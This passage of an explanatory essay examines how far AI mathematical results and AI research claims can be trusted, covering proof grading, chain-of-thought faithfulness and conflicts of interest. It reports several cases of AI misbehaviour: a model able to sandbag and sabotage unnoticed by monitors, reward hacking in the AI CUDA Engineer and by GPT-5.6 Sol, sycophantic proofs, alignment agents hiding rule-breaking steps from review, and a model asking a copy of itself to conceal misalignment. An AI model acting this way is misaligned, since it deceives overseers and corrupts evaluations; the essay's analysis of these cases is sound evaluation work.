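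$$\frac{a}{b+c}+\frac{b}{c+a}+\frac{c}{a+b}-\frac12.$$

Nesbitt's inequality, a standard result, says that the three fractions add up to at least 3/2, so the whole expression is at least 1.

Guessing this way fails on a very similar problem. If the middle term is doubled, the same two tests give 1.5 and 3, which would suggest a minimum of 1.5. But a = c = 2 and b = 1 gives 4/9 + 1/2 + 4/9, or about 1.39. Someone who checked only the answer to the first problem would not find out that the method can fail.

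### How much a right answer was worth

Grok 3 mini got the right answer to 143 of the 200 problems, but only 12 of those solutions passed all four checks on the steps. The other 131 correct answers came from unsound solutions.

The odds rule shows that a right answer was weak evidence of a sound argument. Before anyone checks the answer, the odds that one of Grok 3 mini's arguments is sound are 12:188. If a sound argument always gives the right answer, a right answer multiplies those odds by 1/(131/188), or about 1.4. The probability that the argument is sound rises from 6% to only 8.4%.

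The same calculation for several models gives:

| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps | Right answers that had sound steps | Effect of a right answer on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 8% | × 1.4 |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 13% | × 1.7 |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 24% | × 1.7 |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 57% | × 4.9 |

Of the four, o3 had the lowest answer score but gave sound arguments most often. A limit on the length of solutions probably lowered its answer score, since its score for complete solutions rose to about 31% when Sheng and colleagues relaxed the limit.

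These figures depend on automatic graders, which Petrov and colleagues had found unreliable. Sheng and colleagues compared their graders with human judgements on 80 solutions. The arithmetic grader agreed with people only 71% of the time, but it rejected few solutions. The grader that looked for logical gaps rejected by far the most and agreed with people 96% of the time. Grading errors therefore probably don't explain most of the drop.

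A right answer is better evidence of a valid argument when it is hard to guess. In many inequality problems, the extreme value occurs when all the variables are equal, so a model can often guess the constant by trying that case. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains over 5,000 human-graded proofs from a wider range of competitions. On problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% when it also had to give a valid proof, while o3's fell by almost 30%. When two people graded the same proof, they agreed about 90% of the time, which suggests that each grader was wrong about 5% of the time.

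### Proofs in 2026

Models have improved so much since then that the rates in the table are out of date. The first big advance came at the IMO in July 2025. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming that a Google DeepMind system had earned 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The models that *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested on the same competition still scored below 40%.

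A system built on Nvidia's openly available Nemotron models took part officially in the 2026 IMO. The official graders gave it 30 points, one more than it needed for gold, according to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It got full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

The strongest models did better still. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models on the same six problems. A complete proof earned seven points, and a proof missing an essential step earned none. Claude Fable 5 solved all six, both in Anthropic's coding agent and in AutoFyn, the system the report presents. Weaker models failed to solve Problem 3 in 18 attempts. The grading was less authoritative than the IMO's, because a different AI model audited each proof and three past medallists then reviewed the audits.

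For the best models, the gap between answers and proofs has almost closed on olympiad problems. It was still wide on research-level problems when an updated version of *IMProofBench* (2025) tested GPT-5.4. The model scored 75% on questions with a checkable final answer but gave a complete solution to only 49% of the problems. The two figures may not cover the same problems, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

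Grading proofs automatically also remains difficult. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how the MathArena team graded models' proofs for the 2026 USAMO problems. Three AI judges scored each proof, and if their scores were within a point of each other, the team used the lowest, because AI judges tend to be too generous. Small wording problems in the marking schemes often misled the judges, so the team also reviewed every solution by hand.

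### Proof, chain of thought and computation

A model's "reasoning" could mean its written proof, its chain of thought, or its internal computation. For the inequality above, the written proof could be the short argument from Nesbitt's inequality. The chain of thought is the text the model generates before its final answer, which might show it trying a few values first. The computation is the arithmetic operations that produced all this text, and it might have involved recalling the problem from a textbook.

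A reader can check the written proof without knowing anything about the other two. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that models' correct proofs tended to be shorter than their proofs overall, so a longer proof is not necessarily a more careful one.

Judging how the model reached its answer is harder. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if its steps match the process that actually produced the answer. ("Faithful" means something else for a formalisation, which has to match a statement or argument in ordinary language.) That process is hard to read directly, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for inconsistencies. If a model is asked whether one river is longer than another, then asked again with the rivers swapped, and argues for "yes" both times, something other than the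 stated arguments probably determined its answers. Models trained to think at length did better on such tests, but their chains of thought were still not entirely faithful.

#### Hints that models don't mention

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that superficial cues in a prompt could determine a model's answer, which the model then justified on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it, and *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer. If a model gives the same answer after someone disrupts its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on that reasoning.

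Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. In most cases it didn't. A mathematician reading such a chain of thought could easily credit the model with working out an answer it had taken from the prompt.

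#### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can contain only accurate statements and still leave out the most important factor. For this reason, work described in *Lie to Me* (2026) separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can tell from the chain of thought what a model is doing.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitorability is lower for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's technical documentation calls this "a substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes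 carry out sabotage unnoticed.

These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to avoid detection, so they show what it can do but not how often it does it. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, the chain of thought should still be fairly informative about a long proof, because Astra probably can't work one out without writing much of it down. It would be less informative about a quick judgement, such as whether to accept someone else's proof.

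### From a good record to trust on new problems

Suppose a model has a long record of correct answers, and someone wants to use it for a question whose answer nobody can check. The argument for trusting it is roughly this:

1. The model was right on problems where people could check it.
2. The new problem is similar to those problems.
3. The model's training gives it similar incentives on both.
4. The checked results are a fair sample of its work, not a selection of its successes.
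5. Therefore, the model will probably be right on the new problem.

People rely on this kind of argument whenever they hire a mathematician, and it is often a good one. But each premise can fail.

#### Similar problems

Problems that look alike can require different abilities. In early 2025, models' proofs at the USAMO were much worse than their AIME scores would have suggested, although both are competitions for American high-school students. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found similar differences within university mathematics. Models did almost perfectly in areas where proofs often follow a standard recipe, such as complex analysis, but struggled with proofs that required searching a finite set of possibilities for a construction. Performance also varied widely between related areas of discrete mathematics.

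#### Similar incentives

Developers can reward a model for correct answers only where they can check them. Elsewhere, they have to reward whatever a grader approves of. If the grader overrates proofs as much as o3-mini overrated its own, training may teach the model to write convincing arguments rather than sound ones. Developers would see no sign of this in a good record on checkable problems.

#### A fair sample

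Six olympiad problems are a small sample, even when nobody has picked out the successes. A model that solves 61% of such problems would solve all six about 5% of the time. Running the model again on the same six problems shows how consistent it is but gives little evidence of how it would do on others.

Checking answers also makes a system look more reliable than its individual attempts are. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 60% chance of being right. If someone can check the answers and allows five independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one right answer is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. That is the success rate of the model and the checker together. On a question that nobody can check, the user has to accept one attempt, which still has only a 60% chance of being right.

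The lack of an automatic checker is probably the most important reason to be cautious about trusting AI systems outside mathematics. The proof checker Lean can reject thousands of bad proofs before it accepts a good one, but no equivalent can reject bad advice about, say, which research project to fund. A model's success with Lean is little evidence of how good its first suggestion would be.

#### The case for trusting the record

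A model's record of correct final answers is still some evidence of the quality of its full solutions. *IMProofBench* compared models' final answers with expert grades for their full solutions and found a correlation of 0.51, so one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other (0.51² ≈ 0.26). *IMProofBench* calls final answers "a useful proxy" for ability but considers human grading a better measure.

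Ability in competitions also transfers to research to some extent. The models that improved at olympiad proofs between 2025 and 2026 got better at research mathematics too, and skills such as careful algebra and spotting false assumptions are likely to help in both. When nobody can check an answer, the model's record may be the best evidence available, and ignoring it would mean treating strong and weak models alike.

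The inference is strongest when people have graded the arguments as well as the answers, counted every attempt, and covered many kinds of problem. Testing the model on a sample of the new work is better still. The First Proof project, organised by leading mathematicians, did this for research mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that expert graders spent two days at Harvard reviewing models' proofs. They counted a proof as basically correct if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, a standard that journals often use.

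According to Scientific American, the verdict was that models are becoming useful but "deeply flawed" research assistants. The models were particularly good at finding obscure references in the literature, as GPT-5 had been with the Erdős problems. Some proofs were so borderline that the final scores were slightly uncertain, even though experts read every one.

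## When the system has a stake in the answer

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, the company behind the AI Scientist, published a report on a system that it said could make common AI calculations run 10 to 100 times faster. Other programmers reran the code, found that some of it was slower than the original, and traced false gains to a flaw in the scoring.

The system had a stake in the answer because it was rewarded for a high score. More generally, a system has a stake when its training or search rewards one answer over another, or when its maker or checker gains from one. For example, the system may be rewarded for pleasing the user, it may be reporting on itself or its successors, or its maker may make money from the result. A system can have a stake without wanting anything in the way a person does.

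### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI models do most of their computing on graphics processors, or GPUs. Programmers usually build the calculations from ready-made operations in a library called PyTorch. A specialist can often speed up an operation by rewriting it in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs directly.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models to translate an operation into CUDA and then propose new versions, four at a time. The system runs and times each version and compares its output with PyTorch's. It then gives the models up to five correct versions, ordered from slowest to fastest, to improve on.

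Lange and his co-authors tested the system on the 250 tasks in KernelBench, a public benchmark. It matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of them, with a median speed-up of 1.52 times on those 186 and 1.34 times on all 250. For a few operations, the reported speed-up was 50 times or more. The company's announcement stressed the larger figures, as Halfacree describes in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

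A programmer who posts as @main_horse reran one program with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times and found that it was about three times slower than PyTorch. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that the system had exploited the way the scoring code used memory, which in some cases let a program avoid the check for correctness. *KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a common trick of this kind, in which the program does nothing, and so runs very fast, while the scoring code reads PyTorch's correct answer, which is still in memory.

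Halfacree reports that Sakana had already thrown out some early results because programs had reused PyTorch's answers. Sakana therefore knew about this sort of cheating and still missed other cases. By 24 February it had apologised, tightened the scoring and promised to revise the paper. In the revised report, Sakana thanks @main_horse and says the exploit worked in "a small percentage of cases", but it still gives the median of 1.52 and the speed-ups of 50 times or more.

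Some of those large speed-ups may be real. One, a 57-fold speed-up, was for multiplying by a diagonal matrix, a square table of numbers that are all zero except along one diagonal. For a table with 4,096 rows, multiplying by every number, including the zeros, takes about 69 billion multiplications, while skipping the zeros takes only 17 million. A program that skips them deserves its high score, although the score reflects how wasteful the original was more than how clever the new program is.

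#### How a few false scores change the result

Sakana's follow-up work gives a better idea of how much exploitable flaws in the tasks can inflate results. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a later version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with these flaws. Some of the programs that exploited the flaws had false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

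A small percentage of false results is enough to inflate an average. Suppose 98 programs out of 100 have a true speed-up of 1.5 times and the other two have false ones of 80 times. The average is about 3.1, but the median is still 1.5. Sakana's median was therefore much more trustworthy than its headline figure.

The search also made the false results easier to find among the fastest programs than in a random sample. Sakana's archive contains 30,615 programs. If one in 1,000 cheated, a random sample of 30 would have only a 3% chance of including one. But the cheating programs would be near the top of any ranking by speed, which is why Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends inspecting high-scoring programs by hand.

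The lab also suggests comparing each reported time with what the hardware can do. Multiplying two ordinary tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers takes about 137 billion operations, and an Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the number format the lab used. A program with a reported time of less than 0.138 milliseconds must be doing something other than the full multiplication. The test is easy to run and doesn't depend on trusting anybody, but it only catches cheating that produces an impossible speed. The tester also has to base the limit on the work the task actually requires, since a legitimate program for the diagonal matrix could easily take less than 0.138 milliseconds.

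Another approach is to limit the reward for cheating. *CUDA Agent* (2026) notes the problem with Sakana's work and describes a system that receives a reward of −1, 1, 2 or 3 instead of one that grows with the speed-up. A false speed-up of 100 times then gets no more reward than a real one that reaches the top grade. It still gets more than an honest failure, so the scoring code has to work properly too.

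### Three time horizons for one model

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking. NIST, the US standards institute, warns that it can also affect evaluations, which are meant to measure what a model can do.

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated in more of the tests than any public model METR had run in the same setup. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

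The result depended almost entirely on what METR did with the cheating it detected:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The figures are so far apart because they depend on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester leaves those five tasks out.

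METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. That is sensible for someone who needs the work done, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. It can also overestimate it, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success. Excluding the detected cases instead left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

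METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model's abilities on software and research tasks were not far beyond those of other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

### Answers that please the user

Developers often train a model partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. This can make the model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong.

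In *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev changed competition problems so that the theorem to be proved was false. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, still went along with the false theorem about 29% of the time. If it also offered a proof of every true theorem, then for a reader who couldn't check the proof, being offered one would multiply the odds that the theorem is true by only 1/0.29, or about 3.4.

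A proof assistant removes most of this problem, because its kernel rejects a proof of a false theorem regardless of what the user hoped to prove. Outside mathematics, a user can ask the model for the case against a claim in a separate conversation. If the model argues just as confidently for both sides, its agreement with either is very weak evidence.

### Findings about the system itself

#### Anthropic's automation index

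In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 ("leads"), AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August, up from less than 1% in February, and none had reached AL5.

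Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of its AI research and development Claude leads. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then studied how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level of AI involvement. Using a separate model helps catch a mistake made in one conversation, but helps much less if both models share a mistaken idea of what counts as leading.

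Small errors at the boundary between AL3 and AL4 could change the figure a lot. A little over 90% of the work was at AL3 (AI collaborates closely with a person) or higher. If the grader wrongly graded one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true share at AL4 would be about 19% instead of 26%.

The low figure for February is some evidence against such an error. If more than a tenth of the work was at AL3 by then, a grader that graded one in ten AL3 tasks too high would have put February's figure above 1%. This assumes that Anthropic graded both months the same way. The rise is therefore probably real, even if the exact percentage is doubtful.

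It is also hard to say whether a high figure serves the company's interest. It advertises Claude, but it also supports calls for regulation and for slowing AI development, which Anthropic's chief executive has made himself. At least one other figure in the same release was calculated in a way that tends to make the company look worse. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research computing went to safety, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company counted computing that served safety and capability equally as capability.

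The best check would be for outsiders to grade a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's grades. A sample of 300 tasks would give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its employees, so such a check should be possible.

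#### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research is work on making AI systems behave as people intend. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave some of this work to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing the results.

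Each method got a score on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

Raising a benchmark score from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent can't do well by improving only the easiest benchmarks.

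The most useful test was an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. For all ten kinds of behaviour, the method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and tested it on larger models and with Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They didn't use the Petri results to choose a method, so those results avoid the bias of picking the highest of many noisy scores. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every case.

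That bias does affect the comparison with people. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On all seven kinds of behaviour they covered, the best agent method beat the best human one. But the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts, and the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Even if all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by noise, the highest would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

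They also excluded about 38 of the 1,601 recorded runs (2.4%) for cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a rule-breaking step from the automated review. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so they may have shared blind spots. If it caught 60% of the cheating, the true rate was 4%. The hidden benchmark gives some protection, because a trick that works only on the visible tests won't help much on one the agent has never seen.

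The stake was more direct in an early trial in which an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released version on the ten kinds of behaviour. The team warns that this does not show that the model is well aligned overall. A fault that none of the tests measure could pass from one model to the next without affecting the scores.

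The authors designed and ran all of these tests, but they have published their code and benchmarks, so other researchers can repeat much of the work. That makes the results easier to check than Anthropic's index, which relies on private records.

### The maker's interest

Mint (2026) reports that after finding his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it, because the company was about to go public. The proof came out five days later.

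The debut is no reason to doubt the theorem, which the Lean community checked with its own tools. But investors care much more about what Claude can do than about prime numbers, so the claim about Claude's abilities is the most valuable one for the company. The evidence for that claim is weaker, and it is one of the hardest to check, because Alpöge has not released the record of his work with Claude.

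OpenAI chose the physicist who assembled the review committee for the Yang–Mills proof. There is no sign that the committee was lenient with the company, and anyone who distrusts the committee can rerun the Lean code, which is now public. OpenAI's choice matters more to whether the formal statement amounts to half of the prize problem, because that question requires judgement.

A company can also influence a check by controlling what the checker may publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But it says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal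 oversight.

The critical parts of METR's report are good evidence that METR was not simply flattering OpenAI, but they can't show what would have happened to a much worse finding. Similarly, Google's ScientistOne did best in an audit that Google designed. The results may be correct, but Google chose which faults the audit would look for.

### Does a motive count against a result?

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. Anthropic's stock-market debut can't invalidate any step in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how much its author stands to earn. On this view, people who discount a result because of a motive are avoiding the work of finding a mistake.

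A motive doesn't make a proof wrong, but readers usually have to rely on more than the proof. A motive affects how far they should trust somebody's word, which questions that person chose to answer, and what they left out. Suppose a disinterested laboratory announces success in 90% of cases where its method works and 10% of cases where it doesn't. By the odds rule, its announcement multiplies the odds that the method works by 9. If a laboratory with money at stake announces success in 90% of cases where its method works and 45% of cases where it doesn't, the multiplier is only 2, so its announcement is weaker evidence.

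An admission that goes against the interests of whoever makes it is unusually good evidence. OpenAI had little to gain from reporting that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, so it probably would not have said so if it weren't true.

A certificate lets a reader check a result without trusting whoever produced it, but the producer may still have chosen an easy case or left out failures. Suppose a company advertises its factoring program with the correct result 8,051 = 83 × 97. Since 8,051 is 90² − 7², its factors are (90 − 7) and (90 + 7). Any number whose two factors are close together is easy to split this way, and the company could have picked 8,051 for that reason. The program could also have failed on a thousand other numbers without the company reporting it. A customer would learn much more by choosing the numbers to test.

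Epoch AI guarded against selective reporting in its test on 68 Erdős problems by having Thomas Bloom pick the problems and by reporting the failures. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts lack this safeguard because the company hasn't published the problems its model failed to solve. Even if every manuscript had a perfect Lean proof, readers still wouldn't know what those problems were.

#### How a layperson can judge

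Most people can't assess the experts' arguments for themselves. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered what they can do in "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001). He identified five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use when experts disagree:

1. the arguments the experts give, including how well they answer each other;
2. whether other experts agree;
3. what people who can judge expertise think of them, as shown by their credentials, for example;
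4. their interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Interests are only one item on Goldman's list, so the others can outweigh a motive. In the Yang–Mills case, the committee's excellent credentials count strongly in its favour. The five physicists' agreement adds less than it seems to, because one of them recruited the other four and they worked together. Goldman similarly argues that another expert's agreement is extra evidence only if that expert would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false.

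He also observes that a layperson will find it hard to notice a bias that a whole field shares. This is a problem for AI research, since the people who know most about the leading models often work for the companies that sell them. Academics who fear that AI will devalue their work may have the opposite bias.

Goldman's partial answer is that claims only experts can judge sometimes become claims anyone can judge. Few people can predict an eclipse, but on the day everyone can see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who knows no number theory can run several checkers on the Riemann proof in Lean and see that they accept it, although that person still has to trust others about what the formal statement means.

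### Judging the output or trusting the process

In his 2025 essay "Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating an AI system's research. Evaluators can examine the output itself, or they can ask whether the process that produced it is trustworthy. Rerunning Sakana's programs is the first kind of check, and asking whether the search rewarded cheating is the second.

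If the output is easy to check, the process hardly matters. A fast program is worth having if someone has tested it properly, even if the system that wrote it cheated on every other task. Chen and colleagues chose alignment problems with public benchmarks partly for this reason. Carlsmith thinks conceptual research, such as arguments about how a much more capable system would behave, is particularly hard to evaluate. There may be no experiment to run, and a persuasive mistake can look much like an insight.

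When people can't check a result directly, they have to rely more on the process that produced it, and a stake in the answer is one of the main reasons to distrust that process. A good benchmark record is weaker evidence here than it would be for predicting performance on another benchmark, because the system may behave differently when nobody can measure the result. A system's argument that its successor is safe should therefore get more scrutiny than an equally plausible argument about prime numbers.

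None of these cases provides evidence that an AI system distorted a scientific result for its own sake, for example to avoid retraining or to make a successor look safer. The pursuit of a higher score is enough to explain what the AI CUDA Engineer did and most of the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol and the alignment agents. The closest thing to an exception is METR's account of incidents disclosed by OpenAI, which included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. That is alarming, but the model was trying to hide misconduct rather than distort a research finding.

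The lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring. A crude exploit leaves a program that anyone can rerun, but a model that slightly understated a risk in a long report might leave nothing obvious to find. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.
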